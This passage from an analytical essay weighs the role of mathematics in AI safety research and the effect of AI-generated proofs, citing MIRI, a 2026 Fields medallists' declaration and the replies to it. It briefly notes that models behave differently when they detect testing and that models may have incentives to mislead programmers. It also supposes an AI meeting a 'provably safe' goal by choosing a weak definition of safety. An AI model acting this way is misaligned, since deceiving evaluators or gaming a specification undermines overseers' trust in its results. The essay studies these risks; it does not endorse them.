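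The other example is an incentive to mislead programmers, which Soares listed in his 2017 replies to Dewey among the failures researchers could predict. Some recent models act differently when they can tell they are being tested, although this doesn't show that they intend to mislead anyone. Such warnings gave people a reason to test for this behaviour and to study the insides of networks. Here too, the idea came before the mathematics, which contributed little.

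Manheim's critics similarly said that his examples supported conceptual work in general, not mathematics in particular. He replied that they were defining mathematics too narrowly, because the people who did this conceptual work had called it mathematical AI safety. His account of the history is fair, but it doesn't show that the theorems were needed. Dewey reports that academic researchers, including Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, took up MIRI's questions about how to specify values and keep AI systems open to correction, but were much less interested in its work on ideal reasoning. This fits Yudkowsky's view that clear statements of problems are worth more than difficult proofs.

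### When AI writes the proofs

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared that within a few months AI systems had become able to solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. In AI safety, these systems have already improved a regret bound, found the gap in the bounded version of Löb's theorem and written most of the Lean proofs about programs that collude.

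The medallists see solving problems as a means to understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. AI companies now use these problems as benchmarks and often announce solutions before anybody has explained the methods or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

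In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks building on computer-checked, machine-generated proofs will extend mathematics in the same way, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most. But he says universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, and that the medallists missed a chance to call for change.

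For AI safety, Nguyen is right about certificates. If Lean has checked a proof that a program never opens a safe, the safe's owner needs to understand the statement and its assumptions but can ignore the proof. The medallists' concern applies to theories that people want to use to design something. A team that trains AI systems by debate needs to know why the honest side wins, so that it can recognise arguments where that reason doesn't hold.

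### Definitions and assumptions as the bottleneck

Suppose that a safety result takes ten weeks to state, 30 to prove and ten to test against real systems. If AI makes the proof 30 times faster, the total falls from 50 weeks to 21. Making the proof another ten times faster saves less than a week, because most of the remaining time goes into choosing the definitions and checking whether the assumptions hold. The numbers are invented, but the agendas show the same pattern. Researchers must state Physicalist Superimitation precisely before they can use a prover on it, and Buhl and colleagues can't use a prover to find out whether the arguments in real debates are stable.

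When proofs are easy to produce, definitions and assumptions become the main limit on progress, but definitions also become easier to test. A researcher could propose 50 definitions of an agent that accepts correction and have an AI system look for cases where each one gives an absurd result. MIRI's researchers had to discover by hand that their two standards for reasoning about mathematics were hard to combine. With a good automated prover, they might have found this out much sooner and had more time to look for a better standard.

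Checking assumptions about trained networks is harder to speed up than writing proofs, because somebody has to measure the networks. This gives people who want theory to follow experiment a stronger case than they had in 2016. When proofs took longer to write, a theorist could reasonably spend years on one before asking whether its assumptions held anywhere. Now it makes more sense to check the assumptions first, at least when there is already a system to examine.

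AI systems can propose definitions too. But a system told to make a design provably safe might succeed by choosing a weak definition of "safe", and Lean would accept the proof. As a precaution, people could settle the definition before the search for a proof begins, as they had with the Jacobian conjecture, and agree on some cases the definition must rule out.
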